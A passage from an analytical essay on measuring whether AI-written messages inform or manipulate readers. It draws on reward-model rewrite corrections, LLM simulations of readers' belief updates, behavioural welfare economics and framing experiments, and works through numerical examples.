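Blumenau and Lauderdale needed 336 arguments and thousands of people to judge them. A language model can write that many renderings of a message in minutes. If it could also predict what readers would believe after reading each one, an evaluator could run any of the three designs without recruiting anyone. So far, models seem much better at rewriting messages than at predicting readers' beliefs, though rewriting has its own bias, which the evaluator has to remove.

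### What a rewriter changes by accident

One method for removing this bias comes from research on reward models, which score the responses of other language models and stand in for human preferences during training. For example, comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short responses won't show whether it favours length, because the long ones may also be more helpful or better formatted. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) instead has GPT-4o rewrite each response, with instructions to change only one attribute.

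Let R(y) be the reward for a response y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be y rewritten to have the attribute or to lack it. For a response that has the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate of its effect is

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a response that lacks it, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

The evaluator averages these score differences over many responses. However, when GPT-4o rewrites a response to change one attribute, it nearly always corrects typos too, and it may alter length, tone or formatting. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel. A review full of typos, beginning "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o made it start with "Great" and fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore that starting with a vowel lowers this review's score by 2 points, but the typos almost certainly caused the difference.

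Tidying up during a rewrite makes the attribute look worse when the rewrite removes it and better when the rewrite adds it. These errors cancel in the overall average if responses with and without the attribute are equally common and equally untidy. They don't cancel if one kind of response is untidier, or if the evaluator cares about only one kind.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the response a second time, back to its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other. For a response that has the attribute, the estimate becomes

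R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

In the example, the second rewrite starts with "It was great to see", still has no typos and still scores −5.6. The estimated effect of starting with a vowel is now zero, as expected.

The proof that the errors cancel on average needs two assumptions. The first is that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that the reward is a sum:

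R = g(w, z) + h(e)

Here w is the attribute, z covers features that rewriting never affects, such as the topic, and e covers features that it may change by accident. Tidy text then earns the same bonus whether or not it has the attribute. The first rewrite scores g(0, z) + h(e₁) and the second scores g(1, z) + h(e₂). By the first assumption, e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution, so h(e₁) and h(e₂) have the same mean. The average difference is therefore

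g(1, z) − g(0, z)

which is the effect of the attribute. With a single rewrite, the original's own h(e₀) takes the place of h(e₂), and nothing makes its mean the same. Reber and colleagues offer the proof only to show that the method can work, not that the assumptions usually hold.

They also tested the method by adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew with the share of misspelt words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose scores should hardly depend on length. Both rewrite estimates were near zero, but the single one drifted downwards as the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive. In a third test, with 5,148 responses,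 they measured the effect of helpfulness while varying how often helpful responses were also complex. The simple comparison changed with that proportion, but both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, especially the double one.

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the bias towards long responses may be mainly an artefact. One of their samples shows how this can happen. An answer about video games, typed mostly in lower case, scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer rewrite scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, the result scored 0.147. The apparent effect of length is 0.038 when the longer version is compared with the original, but only 0.007 when it is compared with the second rewrite.

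### Correcting a neutral rewrite

An evaluator can apply the same correction to a message. In the invented drug example, the assistant leads with "halves the risk" and leaves the reader at 70. If the assistant led with plain percentages in its own prose, the reader would end at 48. Suppose the evaluator has a model write this neutral version, and the model also tightens the sentences and improves the layout. This polish adds 4 points, so the reader ends at 52, and the fixed design gives 70 − 52 = 18 instead of 70 − 48 = 22.

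Next, the evaluator has the model turn the neutral rewrite back into a message that leads with "halves the risk". The restored version has the polish too, so it takes readers to 74, and 74 − 52 = 22. The correction works in the same way for the other designs if the rewriter produces all four renderings:

| Design | No polish | Original against rewrites | Restored version against rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
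| Fixed | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| Averaged | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Set-based | 24 | 20 | 24 |

A four-point difference can change a verdict. With a threshold of 15, a message that leads with the patient's story passes the fixed test after a single rewrite (64 − 52 = 12) but fails when the evaluator uses the restored story (68 − 52 = 16).

The second rewrite doesn't correct the smallest shift, though. The prior of 40 comes from people who haven't read anything, so subtracting it doesn't remove the effect of polish. The lowest rendering rises from 46 to 50, and the shift attributed to the content grows from 6 points to 10. Even if some rendering of the content moved nobody, polish alone could make the content appear to have an effect in every rendering.

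Whether the 4 points are an error depends on what the evaluator is asking. Polish is part of presentation, so 18 is the right answer if the evaluator names the rewriter's own version as the default rendering. An evaluator who wants to know what the slant alone adds needs the correction.

It also works only on average. Reber and colleagues average over thousands of texts, but an evaluator may have only one message to judge. If polish adds 7 points to one rewrite and 1 to the other, the estimate is off by 6. The evaluator therefore needs many pairs of rewrites, as persuasion researchers need many texts per condition.

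### When the polish doesn't cancel

Polish may not have the same effect on human readers in every message. A clean layout could help them follow percentages but add little to a slogan, and it might even spoil a patient's story that seemed sincere because it was clumsy. If polish adds 4 points to plain percentages and only 1 to "halves the risk", the restored version reaches 71 and the estimate is 19. The scale also has a ceiling, so a reader who is already at 98 can't go up by 4.

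The rewriter's errors may also depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model told to be neutral might add hedges, and one told to be persuasive might add enthusiasm. The estimate would count both as effects of the original slant. Something similar happened when Reber and colleagues rewrote text that had no clear sentiment. The second rewrite of a question about folding clothes to the same size described them as "annoyingly the same size".

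Nor can the second rewrite recover what the first threw away. To neutralize a patient's story, the rewriter may delete the patient and then have to invent another. If the original story was unusually moving and the new one is ordinary, readers of the restored version might reach 62 instead of 68, and the estimate would fall from 16 to 10. The correction would have removed the very thing that made the message persuasive. (A sender who knew the rewriter's habits could take advantage of this.)

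Rewrites can also change facts. In one review, the first rewrite changed "my girlfriend" to "an ex-girlfriend", and the second kept the error. The error cancels out of the estimate because both rewrites contain it, but both now differ in content from the original.

Showing the original to a third group of readers would reveal some of these problems. If rewriting changed only the lead, the original and the restored version should have the same effect, so a gap between them means that something else changed. Reber and colleagues use this check on reward scores. The check needs large groups when the readers are people. If readers' beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 200 give a margin of error of about 5 points on the gap, which is too wide to detect a 4-point effect from added polish. Two groups of 1,000 reduce the margin to about 2 points. Reber and colleagues rewrote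 25,000 reviews twice for roughly $60 and scored the results with a reward model. This scale and low cost give evaluators a reason to simulate the readers as well.

### Matching simulated readers to real ones

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated readers with real ones person by person. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. For each topic, participants then read three comments from the Reddit forum r/changemyview, rated their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they found them.

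Six models then simulated every participant: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received the same comments, along with the participant's initial view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

On average, the models' final views were close to the participants', and only Llama's differed significantly in a consistent direction. But the typical error for an individual ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini to 0.90 for Llama, on a scale where neighbouring answers are 1 point apart. All six models changed their views more often than people did, but in smaller steps. When the models also had to guess the initial views, the final views of all six differed significantly from the participants'. An evaluator would therefore still have to ask real people what they believed beforehand. Demographic details and personality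 scores made no consistent difference.

The rankings of comments matter more for a presentation test, because it depends on knowing which text moves readers further. The models' rankings were almost unrelated to those of the people they were simulating, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. This is partly because people disagreed so much with one another that even a perfect model of the average reader would have matched individuals poorly. But the models also tended to rank the same comments highly whoever they were simulating, so their rankings showed a consensus that didn't exist among the people.

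Pohl and colleagues also varied the wording of the survey. Half of the participants saw a negated statement, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income". This affected people's initial views on two of the topics, but it had no significant effect on how far the comments then moved them on any topic. Three models did show significant effects on belief change: Gemini on basic income and weight-loss drugs, Claude on basic income, and Llama on weight-loss drugs. These are the average changes in support for basic income:

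| | Statement in favour | Statement against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | −0.43 | −0.36 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.50 | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.54 | −0.05 | 0.49 |

Gemini had the smallest individual errors of the six models. An evaluator who chose it for that reason and ran the experiment without people would have reported a framing effect seven times as large as the human gap, which was not statistically significant. The experiment varied the wording of the survey statement, not of the comments, so it is only indirect evidence about rewritten messages.

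### Exaggerated effects

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It simulated an experiment in which people saw news-style frames about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated government spending. The frames moved the human participants' views on the same topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average. When the model Qwen3.8-27B simulated respondents from demographic profiles, the frames moved their views by 0.64. The paper's own method, which gives each simulated person stable departures from their party's line, reduced this shift to between 0.39 and 0.48.

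An overreaction of this size could easily make a harmless message fail. Two renderings that leave people 3 points apart would leave simulated readers about 19 points apart, above a threshold of 15.

In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers had Republican participants read news that a language model had rewritten to remove bias, then had OpenAI's o3-mini simulate 176 participants matched to them one by one. The rewrites made people more receptive to news across party lines, but the model overestimated this effect.

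Dividing simulated effects by a constant would not reliably correct them, because the error varies in size and direction. In Bang and colleagues' experiment, another model, Gemma, overreacted by a factor of about 4.5 rather than 6.4. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites one study in which simulated readers overstated the effects of rewriting headlines, and another in which raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect in headline data from the website Upworthy.

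Checking that the simulated answers look realistic isn't enough to catch these errors, as Li and Ji (2026) show in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used language models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment with 11 interventions in 62 countries. The models' errors about individual answers were only 7% larger than those of simple regressions, but their errors about the effects of the interventions were more than twice as large, at about 9 percentage points compared with 4.4. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 cases. A presentation effect is also a difference between conditions, so simulated estimates of it could have the same problem.

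Li and Ji also edited some of the interventions. Reversing the persuasive force of a message about scientific consensus lowered the predicted effect on beliefs by 4.5 points, as it should, but removing the force raised the predicted effect on people's actions by 3.5 points. Their three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better. But in Bang and colleagues' tests of how people's opinions fit together, the frontier model GPT-6.1-Sol was further from human data than either of the smaller models.

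### Evidence in favour of simulation

The best evidence for simulated readers comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the simulated and actual results had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. According to the published version of the study, GPT-4's training data ended before many of the experiments were published, so the model can't simply have memorized those results. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

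These findings don't rule out exaggerated effects, because the correlation would be the same if every simulated effect were six times too large. Bang and colleagues' simulated frames also had a correlation of 0.85 with the human pattern. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, likewise found that models often matched the direction of human effects but did not consistently match their size. Predicting effects across many experiments may also be easier than distinguishing two renderings of the same content that might differ only in their opening line.

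Better simulators could narrow the gap. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated reader that keeps explicit probabilities for several linked beliefs and updates them after each message. A language model judge gave it 81.3 out of 100 for resembling a human, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for an ordinary simulated reader. But this score measures realism, which Li and Ji found to be a poor guide to effects. The choice of simulator also changed the ranking of the persuading models.

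### Using simulations alongside people

Simulated readers may be more useful for deciding which renderings to test. For the set-based design, a model could screen hundreds of renderings and pick the ten that seem likely to move people least. The model could exaggerate the effects without harm as long as it ranked the renderings in roughly the right order. The pattern in Bang and colleagues' data suggests that a model might be able to do this, but the comment rankings in Pohl and colleagues' data cast doubt on it.

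Predictions can also be used to make a human experiment more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes treating them as auxiliary measurements within randomized experiments, not as substitutes for people. For example, an evaluator can simulate many readers, then correct the result using a smaller random sample of readers for whom there are both real and simulated answers. If the large simulation gives a presentation effect of 35 points, and the real effect in the smaller sample is 13 points below the simulated effect in that sample, the corrected estimate is 22 points.

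This correction removes the simulation's bias however poor the model is, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise. If individual errors are as large as Pohl and colleagues found, the gain in precision could be small. Much of that gain might come from readers' prior beliefs, which the evaluator has to collect anyway.

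## Welfare economics: choices that hold under every frame

A language model can write hundreds of renderings of a message, but an evaluator still has to decide what to conclude when readers respond to them differently. Economists have a similar problem. They usually judge whether a policy makes someone better off by what that person would choose, which gives no clear answer if the choice changes with how the options are described. One solution is to trust only the comparisons that no description, or frame, reverses. Behavioural welfare economics, the branch of economics that deals with people who choose inconsistently, has developed this into the most complete set-based test available.

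### The unambiguous choice relation

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) divide every decision into a menu of options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person would ignore. Examples are how someone presents the information, which option is the default, and an arbitrary number the person saw beforehand.

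Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding whether a feature belongs to an option or is ancillary by asking whether it would stay the same if the planner made the choice instead. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The arbitrary number matters only to whoever is choosing, so it is ancillary. They accept that analysts may draw this line in different places, much as evaluators may disagree about where a message's content ends and its presentation begins.

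Let C(X, d) be the options a person is willing to choose from menu X under ancillary condition d, and let G be the situations that the analyst is prepared to learn from. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

In other words, the person never chooses y when x is available. They needn't always choose x, because they may prefer a third option. If they sometimes choose x and sometimes y when both are available, the relation doesn't rank the two.

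Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, independently developed a similar model. A person's choice c(A, f) depends on the menu A and the frame f, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their relation considers only two-option menus and ranks x above y if the person picks x over y under every frame.

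### No circles, and no overruling

The difference matters for someone who, in every frame, picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. A relation based on pairs then forms a cycle, and Salant and Rubinstein need an extra condition to rule this out. Bernheim and Rangel also consider what the person picks when all three are available. If the person picks a, c no longer ranks above a, because a was chosen while c was available, and this breaks the cycle.

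The general proof works in the same way. Suppose some options formed a circle under P* and all appeared on one menu. The person would never choose any of them, because each has another ranked above it on that menu. But the model assumes that people always choose something, so no such circle can exist. The proof also requires G to include every finite menu. If such circles were possible, an adviser could lead a client round one and describe every step as an improvement.

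Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. A criterion overrules choice if it implies that a person could have done better than the option they picked in one of the situations in G. Suppose a rival criterion ranks x above y and P* does not. Then in at least one of those situations the person picked y although x was available, and the rival implies that this was a mistake. So a rival that never overrules choice can rank only pairs that P* already ranks. (A criterion that ranks nothing at all also never overrules choice, but it is no use to anyone.)

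### Adding a fourth frame

Suppose a patient can take the drug from the earlier example, start an exercise programme, or do neither. A doctor describes the drug in one of three ways, and the patient picks whichever available option they rank highest under that description:

| Doctor leads with | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Exercise | Drug | Neither |
| Patient's story | Drug | Exercise | Neither |
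| "Halves the risk" | Drug | Exercise | Neither |

The drug and exercise both rank above doing neither in every frame, but which of the two ranks higher depends on the frame. P* therefore keeps two of the three comparisons. Bernheim and Rangel show that when each frame produces a consistent ranking like this, P* ranks one option above another exactly when every frame does.

In a fourth frame, the doctor leads with "999 people in 1,000 gain nothing from this drug", and the patient ranks exercise first, neither second and the drug third. The drug no longer ranks above neither in every frame, so the only comparison left is exercise over neither. A comparison must hold in every frame, so adding a frame can never create a new one. A different fourth frame might have left both earlier comparisons intact, but none could have settled the order of the drug and exercise, because the patient had already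 chosen each over the other.

With enough frames, there may be no comparisons left. Salant and Rubinstein describe a shopper who multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it. A product worth 10 with one advertisement loses to a product worth 1 with 11 advertisements. Any product can win with enough advertising, so the relation can't rank any of them. Bernheim and Rangel similarly warn that if G included every conceivable situation, choices might be almost useless as a guide.

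### How much guidance is left in real data

Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how many comparisons the relation keeps in practice. They used a laboratory experiment in which 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments, and a record of groceries bought by 1,193 people living alone over ten years. Choices went in circles for 53% of the students and for every one of the shoppers. These are the averages for the inconsistent people in each group:

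| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons kept | 80% | 99.2% |
| Options left per menu | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The students chose from every possible menu within two sets of four plans. The menus averaged about 2.5 options, and the relation narrowed these to an average of 1.32. About half of the inconsistent students lost only one of the 12 comparisons, though 9% lost half or more.

The grocery figure probably makes the relation look better than it is. A complete ranking of 120 baskets would have 7,140 comparisons, one for each pair. If a shopper bought each basket once, any two baskets had at most two chances to conflict. The data also didn't include every possible menu, so the proof doesn't apply, and the relation had cycles for 19% of the shoppers.

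More importantly for messages, the menus and prices varied in these data, but nobody reworded the options to influence the choice. A sender who tries many versions of a message on many readers would probably cause far more reversals. These results show that a set-based test can still work when people are inconsistent in ordinary ways, but they don't show how well it would work against deliberate framing.

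### Deleting suspect frames

If the relation leaves too many options unranked, the analyst can remove situations from G. Bernheim and Rangel suggest removing those in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. This doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car, so an analyst should infer their preferences from what they do when they notice the traffic. Evidence of a misunderstanding could come from a simple knowledge test or, in harder cases, from neuroscience.

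Another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples supports deletion. Suppose a shopper prefers tea to coffee but notices coffee first, and when hurried considers only the first item they notice. They choose coffee when hurried and tea otherwise, so the relation leaves the two unranked. An analyst who knew how the shopper decides would disregard the hurried choices and conclude that the shopper prefers tea.

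The objection is that deleting frames requires the judgement that the method was meant to avoid. In the example with four frames, one doctor might delete the patient's story and "halves the risk" as sales talk. Exercise then ranks above both alternatives. A colleague might instead delete the other two frames, on the grounds that patients ignore frequencies and misread "999 people in 1,000 gain nothing". The drug then ranks first. Both doctors can claim to respect the patient's choices, yet they recommend different treatments.

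Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge much of this difficulty. They consider letting people choose which of their own choices should count, but that is another choice that may conflict with the rest, and settling the conflict would require yet another. They also consider following whichever choice the person makes most often. But an analyst can change the count by adding minor variations of a frame, and a rare frame may be the one that helps people choose well. Sometimes a person's choice depends on whether they make it in advance or in the moment, and Bernheim and Rangel write of such cases that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Bouacida and Martin kept every choice in their data, partly because Gul and Pesendorfer had criticized ad hoc deletion.

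One argument for deleting a frame is that whether someone understood their options is a narrower question than what is good for them, and evidence can often answer it. Bernheim and Rangel also recommend checking whether the conclusions change when a disputed frame is put back. An evaluator of messages could similarly remove any rendering after which most readers can't recall the drug's two rates. But this wouldn't settle the dispute over the patient's story if readers remember both rates and are still moved by the story.

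### People who choose the same under both frames

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) point out that researchers usually observe each person under only one frame, and often have no reason to believe that any frame leads everyone to choose what they prefer. Goldin and Reck look for people whose choice doesn't depend on the frame, whom they call consistent, rather than for a good frame.

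They illustrate this with a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up to join the plan. Afterwards, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. The share who joined rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. To learn about preferences from these two figures, Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail here |
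|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | What people prefer doesn't depend on the frame | Employees take the default as advice about saving |
| Frame exogeneity | The frame a person gets is unrelated to how they would choose | The firm hires a different kind of person after the change |
| Consistency principle | People who would choose the same under both frames choose what they prefer | Impatience keeps someone out of the plan either way |
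| Frame monotonicity | The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction | Someone who would have signed up opts out in protest |

An employee who signs up when the default is to stay out has gone against the frame. By monotonicity, they would also have been in the plan under automatic enrolment, so they are consistent. The same reasoning applies to an employee who opts out after automatic enrolment. If Y(0) is the share who join when they have to sign up and Y(1) the share who stay in under automatic enrolment, the share of consistent people is

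Y(0) + 1 − Y(1) = 49.1% + 14.1% = 63.2%

and the share of these who prefer to be in the plan is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 49.1 / 63.2 = 77.7%

So Goldin and Reck can estimate what consistent employees prefer without knowing exactly who they are. The other 36.8% keep whichever default they get, and the four assumptions imply nothing about what they prefer. The share of all employees who prefer to be in the plan could therefore be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%.

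Narrowing this range requires a further assumption about the employees whom the default sways. If they have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, about 71% of them and 75% of all employees prefer to be in the plan. If they go along with the default because they have little at stake, the estimates are 56% and 69%. Without the monotonicity assumption, the range for all employees widens to between 35% and 100%.

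This method also requires judgement, but the analyst has to state it as assumptions, some of which can be checked. For example, Goldin and Reck confirmed that automatic enrolment raised participation in every group they could distinguish by pay, age, sex and race. A fall in any group would have contradicted the monotonicity assumption.

### From choice to belief

These economists studied choices, so applying their tests to belief is an analogy. Under the corresponding rule, a change of belief would count as informing only if it holds under every rendering in the admissible set. Because belief comes in degrees, a message can pass in part, and the smallest shift across those renderings measures how much of the change holds under all of them.

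A more serious difference is that people have some authority over what is good for them, which is why Bernheim and Rangel don't want to overrule their choices. Nobody has the same authority over whether a drug works, yet a false claim that convinces readers in every rendering would pass the test.

Enlarging the admissible set has the same effect on belief as adding frames has on choice. The content gets credit for the smallest number in a list of shifts, and adding to the list can't make its smallest number any larger. In the drug example, where the reader starts at 40, the credit falls as the evaluator adds renderings:

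| Admissible set | Belief under the newest rendering | Smallest shift |
|---|---|---|
| "Halves the risk" alone | 70 | 30 |
| Add the patient's story | 64 | 24 |
| Add plain percentages | 48 | 8 |
| Add frequencies | 46 | 6 |
| Add "999 people in 1,000 gain nothing" | 35 | 0 |

An evaluator can therefore describe the same message as entirely informative or not informative at all, depending on which renderings the set includes. Under the range rule, enlarging the set instead lets more messages pass. The choice of set matters less when presentation has little influence, as with the message about the far more effective drug, which moves readers about equally in every rendering. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the standard one as inconsistencies in choice shrink.

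### One reader and the share of readers

To meet the rule, an individual would have to respond the same way to every rendering. In practice, an evaluator can observe only the share of readers each rendering convinces.

Goldin and Reck's reasoning can connect the two. Suppose no reader initially believed the drug was worth taking, and an evaluator randomly assigned readers to see either plain percentages, which convinced 35%, or "halves the risk", which convinced 60%. If "halves the risk" never puts off a reader whom percentages would have convinced, then either wording would convince 35% of readers, and only "halves the risk" would convince another 25%. By this test, the "halves the risk" message informed 35 of every 60 readers it convinced, and its wording swayed the other 25.

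Without monotonicity, the conclusion is much weaker. Some readers may distrust a slogan and respond better to plain figures, in which case the two shares would be compatible with anything from 0% to 35% of readers being convinced by both renderings. Similar shares can also wrongly suggest that the content works regardless of presentation. If four renderings each convince 75% of readers but each fails with a different quarter, no reader is convinced by all four. Goldin and Reck note a related possibility for choices: most people might pick one option under every frame even though most prefer the other.

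Average beliefs have the same problem. Suppose a story raises belief by 20 points in half of the readers and has no effect on the rest, while a table of figures raises belief by 20 points only in the other half. Both renderings raise the average by 10 points, so a test on averages credits the content with 10 points. But each reader is unmoved by one of the renderings, so a test on individuals credits the content with none. If no rendering lowers anyone's belief, the credit from the test on averages is always at least as large as the average credit from the individual tests.

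Monotonicity seems reasonable for pension defaults, since few people would join a plan only if they weren't enrolled automatically. It is harder to defend for messages, where a story may win over one reader and irritate another. An AI assistant that matches its openings to its readers, like the personalized one described earlier, benefits from these differences.

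## Gain and loss wordings: which renderings say the same thing

The economists' tests, like the three designs, assume that different frames have the same content. If they don't, a reader who seems to respond to the wording may be responding to a change in content. Psychologists have debated whether this assumption holds for pairs of wordings that present one outcome as a gain or as a loss.

### The disease problem

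Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 read about lives saved and another group of 155 read about deaths:

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
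| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 will (78%) |

The certain programme seems to leave 200 people alive and 400 dead in either version, yet support for it fell by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical". They argue that each extra life counts for less as the total grows. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer a certain 200 to a one-third chance of 600. Similarly, 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to a certain 400.

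Their later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describes these answers as violations of invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. It adds an example about lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. When the same statistics were given as deaths instead of survival, the share of people who preferred radiation rose from 18% to 44%.

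Invariance applies only to descriptions of the same choice, and Tversky and Kahneman let the person choosing decide, on reflection, whether two descriptions qualify. Some people might decide that they don't. For example, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to like the certain programme more in that version.

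In another problem, which is harder to explain away, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who chose both had in effect accepted a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is plainly better. Another 86 people were shown the combined gambles, and all of them chose the better one.

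A reader's inferences about the person who wrote the question can't make $240 worth more than $250. An evaluator could look for similar cases in AI messages. If a rendering leads readers to pick an option that is worse in every respect, the evaluator doesn't need to argue about whether they were responding to content.

### What a choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that most discussions of framing use too weak a notion of equivalence. A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent frames, because the speaker's choice of frame can itself be informative. A framing effect counts against someone's rationality only if the frames are also "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from which frame the speaker chose.

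Speakers' wording does seem to reveal something, because they tend to describe a quantity in terms of whatever has increased relative to a reference point, such as its earlier or usual level. In a 2003 experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full. Listeners who heard "half empty" were also more likely to infer that the cup had started full, which was a sound inference given how speakers chose their words.

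In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), Leong, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues tested whether such inferences alone could produce a framing effect. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and finding a player with a "quite unusual" record. Each student read either that he had made 40% of his shots or that he had missed 60%.

One set of students rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. A second set instead estimated how many shots a typical high school player makes. Each student in a third set read that the player had made 40% and missed 60%, along with an estimate from someone in the second set, and then rated him. The third set therefore all read the same description of the player, and only the estimates differed:

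| | From "made 40%" | From "missed 60%" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after one wording | 4.93 | 3.42 | 1.51 |
| Estimated share of shots that a typical player makes | 42% | 49% | −7 |
| Rating after both figures and another student's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 | 1.04 |

Students who read "made" guessed that typical players do worse, which made this player look better by comparison. Passing on those guesses alone produced a gap of 1.04 points, about two-thirds of the original. But the margin of error is about 0.9 points, so inference could explain nearly all of the framing effect or very little of it. Calling the player's record "quite unusual" may also have strengthened the inference.

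If inference explains the effect, people who already know what is typical should respond less to the wording. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues found a smaller effect among basketball experts. But Tversky and Kahneman report that the lung cancer effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Unless those physicians knew little about lung cancer survival rates, this is evidence against inference as a complete explanation. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the more modest claim that implicit meaning can account for several framing effects, and they complain that popular accounts of human irrationality overlook it.

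### Three standards of sameness

An evaluator who wants to include only renderings with the same content could use at least three standards:

- **Logical equivalence:** the renderings are true in exactly the same circumstances.
- **Same evidence for an ideal reader:** they also support the same conclusions about the question at issue. An ideal reader has the actual reader's background knowledge and draws every justified conclusion, including any that follows from the sender's choice of words. This is close to Sher and McKenzie's information equivalence.
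- **Same inference about the sender:** they also suggest the same things about what the sender expects, feels or wants, even where this has no bearing on the question.

Suppose a coach reports either "He made 40% of his shots" or "He missed 60% of his shots", and the question is how good the player is. Here is how many of the two sentences the admissible set can contain:

| Standard | Reader doesn't know the average | Scout knows the average and the player | Reader knows that a coin chose the sentence |
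|---|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same evidence for an ideal reader | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Same inference about the sender | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scout learns nothing about the player from the word "missed", but may still conclude that the coach is unimpressed.

The verdict can depend on the choice of standard. For the first set of students' ratings, we assume that neither sentence lowered anyone's opinion of the player. If both sentences are admissible, "made" has a set-based presentation effect of 4.93 − 3.42 = 1.51 points and an averaged effect of about 0.76. If only "made" is admissible, both effects are zero, and "missed" can no longer serve as the default for "made" in the fixed design.

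Logical equivalence is the easiest standard to check, but using it means counting sensible inferences as effects of presentation. The standard based on inferences about the sender is too strict. Almost any change of words could suggest something about the writer, so few renderings would have an equivalent, and we can't show that a rendering is manipulative if its set contains no others to compare it with.

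Of the three criteria, requiring that both wordings give an ideal reader the same evidence seems best for separating informing from manipulating. Equivalence then depends on the sender, because two sentences can be equivalent from one coach but not from another who chooses words differently. The criterion also shouldn't excuse a sender who invites a false conclusion. If a company leads with "halves the risk" and readers reasonably infer that the benefit is large by the usual standards, the evaluator should treat that implied claim as part of the message's content and check whether it is true.

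### When a coin or a rule picks the wording

A little probability shows how much the sender's habits matter. Suppose the coach says "made" about 80% of above-average players and 30% of below-average ones, and says "missed" about the rest. A reader who starts with even odds should put the chance that the player is above average at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73% after "made"

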